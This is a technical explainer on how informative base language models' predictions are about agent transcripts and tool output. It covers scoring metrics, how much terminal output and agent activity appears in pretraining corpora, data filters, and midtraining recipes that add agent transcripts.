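# How informative base language models are about tool outputs and agent transcripts

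## What would make a base model's predictions about an agent transcript informative?

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large text corpus. Developers then turn it into a chat assistant or an agent through post-training. An agent works on a task by issuing commands. A surrounding program, the harness, runs each command in a shell or passes it to some other tool, and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. The full record of one run is a transcript, which contains tokens from the model (action tokens) and from the tools (observation tokens).

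A base model can put a probability on both kinds, and agent training starts from those probabilities. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) judge base models by how much probability they keep on behaviour that post-training could later select. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at one task against each other, a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to the update. A command that the starting model almost never produces may therefore never earn a reward. Many training set-ups also apply a KL penalty when the agent moves away from a frozen reference model, which is often a fine-tuned checkpoint and not the raw base model. This penalty can preserve only what is already in the reference model's probabilities.

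### One transcript, two kinds of token

The example comes from a run reproduced in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026). A user had changed a personal website, switched to the main branch in git (a version-control program) and could no longer find the changes. The agent checked git's log of recent moves, found the lost commit there, and later tried to apply it to the main branch.

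| Text in the transcript | Where it came from | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|
| `git reflog` | the model | action |
| `New Terminal Output:` | a fixed header | observation |
| `root@03738d59a47f:/app/personal-site# git reflog` | the shell prompt, with an echo of the command | observation |
| `650dba4 HEAD@{1}: commit: Move to Stanford` | git (one of five lines) | observation |
| `git cherry-pick 650dba4` | the model, later in the run | action |

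The model wrote a short analysis before each command, and those words are also action tokens. The string `650dba4` is the start of a hash, a hexadecimal label that git computes from a commit's contents. The string after `root@` identifies the container, the isolated environment where the run took place.

### How to score a text

An experimenter can measure how well a model predicts this record without having the model generate any text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds in the real text and reads off the probability the model gave to each token that actually followed, always continuing from the true token even if the model favoured another. Teacher forcing is useful with base models because they are bad at writing only one side of a transcript. They continue the whole document, including the terminal's lines. When Yu and colleagues connected base models to a harness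 and let them generate, 47.9% of one model's outputs continued in prose where a tool call belonged, and 56% of those went on to invent a tool result or a user message.

Suppose a model has read the task and the token `git`, and assigns these probabilities to the next token: `reflog` 1/2, `log` 1/4, `status` 1/8, `branch` 1/8. A token's surprisal is the logarithm of one over its probability. In base 2, the surprisal is 1 bit for `reflog` and 3 bits for `branch`. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give surprisal in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

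Entropy is the average surprisal under the model's own distribution, here 1.75 bits. It measures how spread out the prediction is, not whether it was right, so it stays at 1.75 whichever token follows. But it does depend on the preceding text, so a model that gets into different situations will show a different entropy for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore report entropy twice, once on 200 of each model's own runs and once on a shared set of 200 transcripts.

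Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually occurred. If `git` also had probability 1/2, the command `git reflog` has a total surprisal of 2 bits over two tokens, or a cross-entropy of 1 bit per token. A different model might split `reflog` into two tokens. If its total is also 2 bits, its average over three tokens is only 0.67, although its prediction is no better. Bits per byte (BPB) avoids this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes. The command is ten bytes long, so both models score 0.2.

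A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about half of the tokens it gives probability 1/2 occur. One transcript is too short to test this. Even a perfectly calibrated model can make predictions that carry no information about the text, as when it gives probability 1/16 to each possible digit of a random hexadecimal string.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the order needs stating. Suppose training has made the agent certain of `reflog`, to which the base model gives probability 1/2. With the agent first, the divergence is the agent's average of log₂(agent's probability / base model's probability), which is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), or 1 bit. With the base model first, the divergence is infinite, because the agent now gives probability zero to commands that the base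 model still allows. Su and colleagues put the trained model first in their training objective, while Zhang and colleagues put the starting model first when they measured how far reinforcement learning had moved their agents.

### What the agent does and what the environment returns

The probability of a whole transcript is a product with two factors per turn: p(action | history) and p(observation | history, action). A single score for the transcript therefore combines how well the model predicts the agent's actions with how well it predicts the observations that follow.

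Predicting the command `git reflog` depends on what a competent agent would do for a user whose changes have vanished, while predicting its output depends on how git behaves and what state this repository is in. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes terminal output as a lossy projection of the container's state, since it shows printed text, errors and file contents but not the whole file system or the running processes. Predicting that output requires keeping track of what earlier commands created or broke. In the example, nothing in the task reveals that the lost commit is titled "Move to Stanford", but much of the rest can be inferred. Each line of a reflog has a hash, a numbered `HEAD@` entry and a type of move. The top entry should also record a checkout, as it does here, because the user had just switched to the main branch.

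Formulas for agent training usually keep only the action factor. The notation of Su and colleagues includes observations in the context but assigns them no probability, because they come from the environment. A base model is trained without this distinction, so both the action and observation factors are meaningful for it.

Skill at predicting an environment and skill at acting in it do not guarantee each other. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One version learned from the correct observations and the other from real observations taken from other moments of play. On unseen moves, the first predicted the outcome correctly 57% of the time and the second 27%. Yet they completed 37% and 35% of tasks on a single attempt, compared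 with 11% for the model without this training. The model was already instruction-tuned and the game is small, so the experiment is not evidence about base models. But it is a good reason not to infer how well a model acts from how well it predicts its environment, or the reverse.

### Informativeness as a gain in log-probability

A raw probability is hard to interpret, because long outputs are always improbable and boilerplate is always probable. The useful quantity is how much the relevant context raises the probability. For an observation:

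gain = log p(output | history, real command) − log p(output | history, unrelated command)

Suppose a model gives the reflog lines a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ after `git reflog` and 2⁻³⁴⁰ after `df -h`, a command that reports disk space. The gain from conditioning on `git reflog` instead of `df -h` is then 40 bits.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines a similar pointwise score, the log-probability of the right answer with the input minus its log-probability without the input. The score can be negative, and so can the gain here. If a command fails unexpectedly, a model given the command may assign the error message a lower probability than a model without it. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages a similar difference over prompts and responses to get their mutual information, which measures how strongly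 the model's responses depend on the prompts.

Experimenters can also keep the command fixed and swap the output. Che and colleagues did this at 710 decision points in ALFWorld, subtracting the log-probability of a mismatched observation from that of the true one. The difference was 9.19 nats larger for the model trained on true targets than for the model trained on mismatched targets, a factor of nearly ten thousand in the odds.

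For an action, the context to vary is what the agent read beforehand. Su and colleagues compared the log-probability of each turn's action with and without a written hint in the prompt, using successful runs on training tasks that the starting model could not solve unaided. In 78% of these runs, exactly one turn accounted for a fifth or more of the hint's total effect, and no run had more than three such turns. Averaging over all the tokens in a run would hide an effect concentrated in so few turns.

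A terminal shell echoes the command, so the observation in the table itself contains `git reflog`. If a swap test replaces only the command with `df -h`, teacher forcing still puts `git reflog` in the model's context a few tokens later, which restores the information the swap was meant to remove. The experimenter has to cut the echo or swap it as well. The gain also depends on the replacement command. Because `git log` lists commits too, replacing `git reflog` with it would give a much smaller gain than `df -h` does.

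Different commands can produce the same output. In a shell, `mkdir` and `git add` both normally print nothing. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports an extreme case from a physics simulator, where shuffling the commands for one step left 41.5% of the resulting pairs of images identical, although the positions and velocities had changed. In such cases, a gain of zero is correct and isn't evidence that the model lacks knowledge of the commands.

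### Randomness and copying

High entropy in a model's prediction doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. On average, a model's cross-entropy equals the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence of the source from the model, and a better model can reduce only the divergence. For example, each digit of a random 32-digit hexadecimal identifier has 16 equally likely values, so each digit has 4 bits of entropy and the whole identifier has 128. No model can do better on average than one that gives all 16 values equal probability at each digit.

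The git example has the same problem on a larger scale. The five lines of reflog output run to about 350 bytes and contain four different hashes, one printed in full at 40 digits and three cut to seven. If none of them appeared earlier in the run, they add 244 bits to the model's total loss, or 0.7 bits per byte of output, even if the model makes no mistakes about git.

A git hash is not strictly random, because git computes it from the commit, but this does not help a model predict it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power, and that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any realistic observer without the seed. They distinguish such unpredictable content from structure that a model can learn, and list randomly generated API keys and hashes among the data with much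 unpredictable content and almost no learnable structure. A model could still recall the hash of a public commit it had memorised, but this would not show that it can predict what a command does.

Tool outputs mix both sorts of content. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as ordinary language and code interspersed with paths, identifiers and checksums, where one wrong character can break a later command. Yu and colleagues delete random tool-call identifiers before scoring. The lowest achievable loss on real terminal output is less certain. In the training runs of Shrivastava and colleagues, cross-entropy on it levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token, which they call irreducible and attribute to variable filenames, byte counts and error formats. "Irreducible" is probably too strong, because a plateau shows only where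 one model stopped improving under one training recipe, and error formats at least look learnable.

Low cross-entropy does not necessarily reflect knowledge, because a model can also achieve it by copying text from earlier in the transcript. The header `New Terminal Output:` opens every terminal observation in the fine-tuning data of Zhang and colleagues, and after a few repetitions any competent model will predict it almost perfectly. The loss on the container's identifier is 48 bits the first time it appears and close to zero at every later prompt. If an agent writes a file and then prints it, the whole output is a copy of text already in the transcript.

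Boilerplate can also make a model's predictions look worse than they are when the model hasn't yet learned the template. The format warnings in Shrivastava and colleagues' harness began at about 5.6 nats per token, a probability of 1 in 270, and fell below 0.05 nats within 60 training steps. A high initial loss on such text mostly reflects the unfamiliar template and is little evidence of how well the model understands terminals. When scoring actions, Yu and colleagues exclude the wrapper around a tool call and count only the function name, its arguments and the accompanying prose. Zhang and colleagues break observation scores down by position and type of content, so that predicting the header isn't mistaken for understanding the output below it.

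The gain in log-probability corrects for randomness better than for copying. Fresh hashes add the same 244 bits to the loss after `git reflog` as after `df -h`, so they cancel in the subtraction. Copying does not cancel when the copied text is part of the context under test. Without the reflog output, the seven hexadecimal digits in the agent's later command, `git cherry-pick 650dba4`, would add 28 bits to a model's loss. With the output in view, a model that copied one of the four hashes at random would have a loss of only 2 bits on those digits, a gain of 26. A model certain of the right commit would gain 28, so only the last 2 bits measure whether the model can identify the commit that holds the lost work.

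## How much tool output and agent activity is in pretraining text?

A base model learns what tends to follow `git reflog` from its pretraining corpus, which is mostly web pages and source code. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining corpora "usually contain almost no agent interactions". This is probably right, but they give no figure and instead cite an overview of the Nemotron 3 models from NVIDIA, where they work.

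NVIDIA's report on one of those models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), fits the claim. It divides the pretraining data into fifteen categories, including web pages of several quality grades, code, academic text and synthetic instruction data. None is for agent transcripts, and the emphasis on agentic tasks comes later, in supervised fine-tuning. But the web pages could still contain transcripts, and NVIDIA's staff know their own corpus better than anyone else's. There is also at least one exception to the claim. The second pretraining phase in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes an agentic dataset of 1.5 billion tokens, which the model is trained on twice. By comparison, eight subsets of NVIDIA's code collections in the same phase total 893 billion tokens.

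Tool output is much more common in pretraining text than agent transcripts. People have pasted terminal sessions and error messages onto the web for decades, so a base model's pretraining text may include a lot of git output but no agent transcripts.

### Where tool output occurs naturally

The most detailed published breakdown is of The Stack v2, an open collection of code and related text. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives token counts for each part of the 913 billion unique tokens used to train the largest StarCoder 2 model. Five parts can contain tool output, but all five also contain a lot of other text, so each count is only an upper bound on the amount of tool output.

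| Part of the corpus | Tokens (billions) | Share | Typical tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% | test results pasted into the discussion |
| Jupyter notebooks with outputs | 14.7 | 1.6% | whatever a code cell printed |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | 1.2% | error messages and stack traces |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | 1.1% | pasted terminal sessions |
| Documentation | 1.6 | 0.2% | sample output and API responses |

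Notebooks are the naturally occurring text most similar to agent transcripts, because they alternate code with its results. Lozhkov and colleagues process them in two ways. One version converts each notebook to a plain script without outputs. The other keeps text, code and output in order and puts a special marker where a cell printed nothing, so a model can also learn which code prints nothing. Notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle come without outputs. For 8.6% of those, the team downloaded the dataset that the notebook loads and added four sample rows and the result of `df.info()`, a command that summarises a table.

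Almost all of this is Python. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that 97.2% of the files in an earlier notebook collection were Python and 0.1% (1,441 files) were bash, the common command shell. The version with outputs included only Python notebooks. A model can therefore learn from notebooks how Python prints a table, but it will learn much less about a shell, except where a Python notebook calls one.

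GitHub issues and question-and-answer sites are the better source of terminal output. A bug report often includes a stack trace, which lists the function calls that were active when a program failed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, rebuilds issue and pull-request threads from a public table of GitHub events going back to 2011. It also includes Stack Exchange, the network that Stack Overflow belongs to. Some developers hold such data back for a later stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) includes a Stack Exchange set of 1.26 billion tokens in its midtraining pool.

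Open corpora have included chat logs since The Pile (2021). *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists the archived Ubuntu support channels among the corpus's components, and *The Common Pile v0.1* has the same channels from 2004 onwards. Neither separates pasted output from conversation, so the size of the whole component is again the only upper bound on the amount of tool output. The true amount is probably far lower, because people in such channels tend to put long output on a separate site and post a link.

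The documentation set draws on package managers and sites such as MDN Web Docs and the Linux kernel documentation. Its sample API responses show the right fields in the right order, but the values are usually invented. No one has published a count of log files committed to repositories.

The Stack v2 contains many commands without their output. Shell scripts make up 13.5 GB (0.7%) of the 1,923 GB of source code in the training set, spread over ten million files. A model can learn from them which commands tend to follow others, but not what those commands print.

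### Bounds for current general corpora

General-purpose corpora publish coarser categories. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3 Mix, a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and GitHub code 6.9%. The rest is mathematical web pages, arXiv papers and encyclopedias. Issues, notebooks, forums and chat logs are not listed separately, so most of the text the model read from them must have been in the web pages. The only strict upper bound on that text is the 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages, which is too loose to be useful.

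The issues, Stack Overflow threads, documentation and notebooks with outputs in The Stack v2 total 37.7 billion tokens. All of that text, included once in Dolma 3 Mix, would make up about 0.6% of the corpus, and tool output would be only a fraction of that. But a small share can still be a lot of text, since 0.1% of the corpus would be 5.9 billion tokens.

NVIDIA's corpora allow a somewhat tighter bound on technical web pages. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Nano* selects Common Crawl pages that contain code and renders them with Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves line breaks and indentation. A language model then deletes boilerplate from each page, and a classifier discards pages with little code. This leaves 427.92 billion tokens, which would be 1.7% of the model's 25-trillion-token training run if each page were used once. According to the report, the cleaning step keeps code snippets,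 configuration blocks, API references and mathematics. That list does not include console output, which a cleaning model could easily delete as noise.

The amount of repository data in these corpora keeps growing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds 173 billion tokens of GitHub code dated up to 30 September 2025. In the earlier *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), this part of the data is raw source code, which contains output only where someone saved it to a file. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also collects issues, pull requests and full commit histories from repositories with more than ten stars.

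### Filters that remove tool output

Corpus builders use filters to remove data dumps, spam and machine-generated text, and tool output often looks like all three. The filtering rules for The Stack v2 are public and precise.

| Applies to | Rule | Tool output at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text files | Keep only if the filename contains "requirement" or is readme, notes, todo, description or cmakelists | a saved session called `output.txt` |
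| Text, JSON and YAML files | Drop above 512 lines | long logs and API responses |
| Almost all files | Drop if under 25% of characters are letters | numeric tables, memory dumps |
| All files | Drop if encoded data (such as base64) fills over half the file or runs past 1,024 characters | certificates, binary data |
| Issue comments | Cut the middle out of comments above 100 lines, keep the last 20 lines | the body of a build log |
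| Issues with one participant | Drop at 7,000 characters or more, or above ten events | an unanswered report with a long trace |
| Issues and pull requests | Drop comments by bots | automated test results |

The filename rule probably removes the most committed logs, because it ignores what is in the file. The rule about letters is more selective. It keeps a file full of reflog lines like `650dba4 HEAD@{1}: commit: Move to Stanford`, in which 64% of the characters are letters, but removes a file full of typical `df` lines like `/dev/sda1 41152736 12873424 26155720 33% /`, in which only 14% are.

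People also make some of these decisions by eye. Fifteen volunteers looked through about 1,000 file extensions for languages that an earlier round had not covered, and excluded 130. The team then cut data formats such as JSON and XML to 8 GB. It also removed Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers, which presumably removed many of the rarer error messages.

Web pages go through different steps. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and dropped spam, pages not in English, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters or heavy internal repetition. Together these rules removed 84.6% of the documents.

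The team then deduplicated the text by removing exact copies, then near-copies, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each passage. Five hundred bytes is about six full lines of a terminal. Installer messages and stack traces through popular libraries easily exceed that and recur on thousands of pages, so they appear much less often in the training data than on the web. The five reflog lines in the git example are shorter than 500 bytes and would remain even if someone had copied them.

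The effect of quality classifiers is harder to assess. Dolma 3's classifier learned to distinguish four sets of good examples from 30 GB of ordinary web text. Three of the sets consist of instructions or conversations with chatbots, and the fourth is ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier probably favours tool output that comes with an explanation, because a forum answer explaining an error message resembles several of these sets and a bare log resembles none. The recipe repeats the best-scoring pages up to seven times and gives extra weight to pages about software development. It is an open question whether Dolma 3 ends up with proportionally more or less tool output than the raw web.

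Older filters had a clearer bias. Some pipelines discarded text that a simple language model of Wikipedia found improbable, and Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that this penalises code, conversation and technical writing. Even pipelines that look for code can miss program output. One of them, described in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), searches web pages for HTML code elements and recognises code by the keywords of common programming languages, which a block of terminal output may not contain. Some developers have started to loosen such rules. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* relaxes a published set of code filters to keep more variety.

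### How pasted sessions differ from transcripts

People who ask for help online paste the terminal output that seems relevant. Failures are overrepresented in these posts because people have little reason to post about a command that worked. A model that learned about shells only from such posts would probably predict errors too often.

The command is often missing as well. An issue may include "I get this error" above a stack trace but omit the command, the directory and the software versions. The model then learns to predict output from a prose description, whereas p(observation | history, action) requires predicting it from a command and the state of a machine. The text after the pasted output can be more useful for the action factor. When a user has lost some commits and an answer suggests `git reflog`, a sensible next command follows a description of the situation, as in an agent's transcript.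 But the thread often ends there, without the output from that user's repository. Singhal and colleagues make a similar point about pull requests, which record a change to the code but lack the environment's response.

Notebooks keep both code and its output, and each step builds on the state left by earlier steps. But the output may not follow from the code above it, because users can run cells out of order and delete failed attempts before saving. In The Stack v2, merging adjacent code cells also discards every output but the last.

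Transcripts are also far longer than pasted sessions. In a snapshot of 859,176 agent runs that Singhal and colleagues collected for midtraining, a third had more than 20 agent turns. Most pretraining of the Nemotron models uses sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and StarCoder2's training began with 4,000. Sequences of those lengths would split a long transcript into pieces, often without the task given at its start.

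### Public agent records and web crawlers

Complete transcripts are now accumulating in public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection from everyday use. GitHub has a service that runs coding agents on its own servers, and it shows each run in a public repository on that repository's website. The team searched nearly two million repositories with at least ten stars and found agent tasks in 40,565. They collected 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, dating from May 2025 to September 2026.

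The logs contain 28,487,431 tool calls with their arguments and results, an average of 45.6 per session with a non-empty log. Shell interaction accounts for 37.4% of the calls, or about 10.7 million, and file operations for 39.9%. Unlike pasted sessions, the logs include the request, every command and the resulting output in order. However, 98.8% of the runs with a recorded agent come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent.

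The number of such records is growing, but unevenly. Excluding a brief spike in code-review requests, sessions on GitHub's service peaked at about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and had fallen to about 840 by September. Another collection, SWE-chat, which gathers sessions from developers who install a recording tool, has grown quickly. The release that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed had 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, with 355,942 tool calls. Richards and colleagues describe a later version with nearly 18,000 conversations from 707 repositories. Benchmark runs are another source. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues assembled 345,667 publicly released transcripts from 21 benchmarks.

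Most agent activity stays private. Microsoft researchers have published statistics on 13.5 million conversations with coding agents, about 37 times the number of tasks in AgentLogs, but they did not release the logs.

An ordinary web crawler would probably miss most of the public records too. Crawlers save web pages, and GitHub's pages show only an abridged log. To get the full logs, Richards and colleagues had to use an undocumented interface that delivers them as a stream of events. Their dataset is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but it is stored as compressed table files, which a crawler that extracts text from web pages would not unpack. A developer can still download the files and deliberately add them to the pretraining data.

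Some agent transcripts do appear on ordinary web pages. In *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, one agent's search results included a published trace of another agent working on the same question. Papers also print transcripts, such as the git run above, and pretraining corpora include papers.

Timing also limits what current models can have read. The web pages in Dolma 3 date from no later than December 2024, months before the first session in AgentLogs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used crawls from as late as mid-2025, when GitHub's service was just starting. Later corpora could contain more, but AgentLogs would be a small part of any of them. Its logs take up 63 GB, or about 16 billion tokens at four bytes per token, which is 0.3% of Dolma 3 Mix. The logs are compressed, so the actual token count is higher, perhaps several times higher, although part of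 the data is billing records and other metadata.

### How to count transcripts in an open corpus

Nobody appears to have published a count of agent transcripts in an open pretraining corpus, though the tools to make one exist. Infini-gram indexes every position in a corpus and returns the number of times an exact string occurs, even across trillions of tokens. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") searches and counts documents.

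Counting transcripts would start with strings that are common in them and rare elsewhere. `bash` is the most frequent tool name in Singhal and colleagues' snapshot, but it is useless as a marker because it occurs all over the web. The third most frequent, `str_replace_editor`, is much more distinctive. It also appears in harness source code and tutorials, so someone would have to read a sample of the matching documents to estimate what fraction are real transcripts.

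The search would miss transcripts from harnesses that use other names. Searching for two markers allows a rough correction, by the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose 400 confirmed transcripts contain one marker, 300 contain a second, and 60 contain both. If the markers occur independently, the second appears in about 60 / 400 = 15% of all transcripts, so the total is about 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. Markers from the same harness tend to occur together, which would make this estimate too low.

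The same approach works for tool output. `Traceback (most recent call last)` opens most Python stack traces, and `HEAD@{` rarely occurs outside git. Counting how often `git reflog` appears with and without `HEAD@{` in the next few hundred characters would show how often the corpus pairs this command with its output. Ettinger and colleagues released both the 9 trillion tokens they selected from and the mix they trained on, so comparing the two would show how quality selection affected such text. Earlier rules and deduplication had already cleaned the larger set, so measuring their effect would also require searching raw Common Crawl pages.

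Searching for exact strings cannot find output that has no fixed wording, and reading random pages is unlikely to turn up rare material. If one document in a million is a transcript, a random sample of 10,000 documents has a 1% chance of containing any. Existing labels can narrow the search. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) assigns a document type to each page in 24 trillion tokens of web text, and Idahl and colleagues released labels for content type and technical content on more than three billion documents. Neither set of labels was designed to identify command output, but a small model could learn to label it. Idahl and colleagues' largest labelling model needs 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents. At that speed, labelling the 104 million documents in the public sample of Dolma 3 Mix would take about 1,070 GPU-hours.

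## What agent data is added before post-training?

Web pages and repositories contain few agent transcripts, so developers add them deliberately, usually in midtraining, a stage of next-token training between pretraining and post-training. Singhal and colleagues give two reasons why transcripts fit badly into ordinary pretraining. First, transcripts are long. The average one in their midtraining data has under 40,000 tokens, which is too long for most pretraining sequences but fits easily into their midtraining sequences of 256,000. Second, pretraining typically has no loss mask, which marks the tokens that count towards the training loss. Without one, a model would learn to predict every file dump and test log in a transcript along with the agent's actions, and it is unclear whether that is desirable. Still, the German and English model mentioned earlier was trained on agent data in pretraining,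 so neither obstacle rules it out.

Developers could instead save all their transcripts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But a very long SFT stage can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning, and Singhal and colleagues have seen this in their own training. Midtraining can also use material that SFT would not. The team reserves its best transcripts for SFT and midtrains on the rest, including runs by older models and tasks that don't suit post-training.

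### The Nemotron recipe

This recipe, published in October 2026, is the most detailed available. The NVIDIA team developed it on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, and trained for up to 500 billion tokens.

| Source | Unique tokens (billions) | Share of training | Tokens read in the longest run (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 216.9 | 40.8% | 205.2 |
| Whole repositories | 104.1 | 20.0% | 100.7 |
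| Replayed pretraining data | about 2,000 | 20.0% | 100.7 |
| Agent transcripts | 39.4 | 10.0% | 50.3 |
| Other long documents | 67.4 | 5.0% | 25.2 |
| Commit histories and multi-file edits | 16.0 | 3.0% | 15.1 |
| Build and CI logs | 6.5 | 1.2% | 6.1 |

The replayed data keeps the model from losing what it has already learned. Transcripts are a small part of the mix, but their 50.3 billion tokens are more than the 37.7 billion counted earlier for the parts of The Stack v2 likely to contain tool output.

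The 12.1 million pull requests come from public repositories with at least ten stars. Each example puts the repository's files and the discussion before the code change, so the model learns to predict the change from its context. Pull requests lack the environment's responses, so the team added logs to supply them.

Some of the logs come from GitHub's service for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change to a project. The others come from LogHub, a public archive of system logs from supercomputers, Windows machines and distributed computing software. The team cut the logs into windows of 120 context lines followed by 16 target lines, removed secrets, and masked timestamps, hostnames, hashes and repeated boilerplate from the loss. The masking excludes much of the unpredictable content that inflates a model's loss on tool output.

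However, most of this material may not look much like an agent's terminal. Supercomputer logs make up at least 30% of it, and CI data makes up at least 12%, or about 0.7 billion tokens in the longest run. The CI data also includes the histories of configuration files, which are not output.

The agent transcripts are far closer to the real thing. There are over a million, covering about 500,000 distinct tasks and 30 million tool calls, roughly as many calls as in the public AgentLogs collection. They include software engineering, terminal work, web search and general tool use. The team has published a breakdown by harness for an early snapshot of the collection:

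| Harness label | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Codex | 19.4% |
| OpenHands | 14.0% |
| Generic coding command line | 12.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 12.2% |
| Terminus | 11.6% |
| Tau-bench (general tool use) | 5.9% |
| SWE-agent | 5.4% |
| OpenCode | 5.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 4.1% |
| Search and browsing | 3.1% |
| Claude Code | 1.3% |
| Chat or unknown | 5.4% |

This variety is intentional, because experience with one harness transfers poorly to others. The team keeps each harness's own instructions and tool definitions but converts all the transcripts to the Nemotron chat format. A model midtrained on these transcripts therefore learns the markers that separate user and assistant turns before any instruction tuning.

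Filters remove runs in which the agent found the solution in the git history or online, along with unfinished runs, malformed tool calls and repetitive loops of file inspection. In the snapshot, the filters removed 8,935 transcripts, about 1%, and 6,960 of those were unfinished. The training loss covers only the agent's turns, because training on tool outputs as well lowered the model's later benchmark scores. The outputs remain in the context, so the model can use them but isn't trained to predict them.

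### Do the transcripts make a difference?

To find out, Singhal and colleagues midtrained an early Lightning checkpoint for 100 billion tokens, once on the full mix and once without transcripts. They then gave both models and the original checkpoint the same SFT of 100 billion tokens. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real GitHub issues that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on a single attempt.

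| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified, mean of six harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 | 48.1 |
| Without transcripts | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 | 49.9 |
| With transcripts | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 | 59.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, natural data alone raised the score by 0.8 points, and adding the transcripts raised it by another 3.0. The team warns that each comparison is a single run and that differences of one or two points may be run-to-run variation. The 0.8-point gain could therefore be noise, and the 3.0-point gain is only modestly larger than the noise. Before a short reinforcement learning experiment, the team re-evaluated what appear to be the same fine-tuned checkpoints. The one without midtraining solved 61.2% and the one with the full mix solved 63.2%, a total gain of 2.0 points instead of 3.8.

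The last column is more convincing. It averages over six harnesses, whereas the first three columns use one harness per benchmark (OpenHands for the two SWE-bench sets). On that average, the model trained with transcripts scores about ten points higher than the one trained without them. A gap that large is hard to attribute to noisy evaluation, though the comparison is still between only two training runs. It also suggests that much of the benefit of transcripts comes from familiarity with different tools and output formats. The experiment cannot separate the effect of harness variety from the effect of including transcripts at all, because no model was trained on transcripts from a single harness.

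Another possible explanation is that midtraining on transcripts in a chat format acts partly as extra SFT, because the transcripts resemble SFT data. The team did not test whether spending the same tokens on a longer SFT stage would work as well, although it reports that the full SFT was already close to saturation.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) also tested the effect of agent transcripts, using two Qwen2.5 base models. It compared midtraining on 68.6 billion tokens derived from pull requests with midtraining on a mix that also included 3.1 billion tokens from real agent runs. With identical SFT afterward, adding the runs raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 54.1% to 56.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but only from 58.2% to 58.5% for the 72-billion-parameter model. These gains may understate the value of transcripts, because the SFT data consisted of the successful runs from the same collection,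 so both versions of each model trained on those runs.

In the same project, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 54.8% of the issues without any SFT, after midtraining on the agent runs and the Python pull requests. It had learned only by next-token prediction, so by the usual definition it was still a base model. Before SFT, only models trained on mixes with real runs could act as agents.

### How much other developers disclose

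Several developers describe a similar stage, but few say how many transcripts it contains.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes midtraining on 1 trillion tokens with a 32,000-token context, then 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. It also reports 160 billion unique tokens of issues and pull requests. It discloses only that the agent transcripts are synthetic and that the later phases include more of them.

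The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar approach. Midtraining used trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of them from whole repositories. The data also included transcripts of a larger Qwen model acting as the agent in six harnesses, including OpenHands, Claude Code and Terminus. The report calls this transcript data large-scale but gives no token count for it. The team's stated aim was to use only as much synthetic data as the model needs for common tasks, because too much can make responses less diverse.

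Smaller research projects report their data more precisely. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) midtrained Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion tokens. The data included about 20 billion unique synthetic tokens, about 10 billion of them from agent interaction, and the team trained on the synthetic part four times. If they used all the synthetic data equally often, agent interaction made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion training tokens, a much larger share than in the Nemotron recipe.

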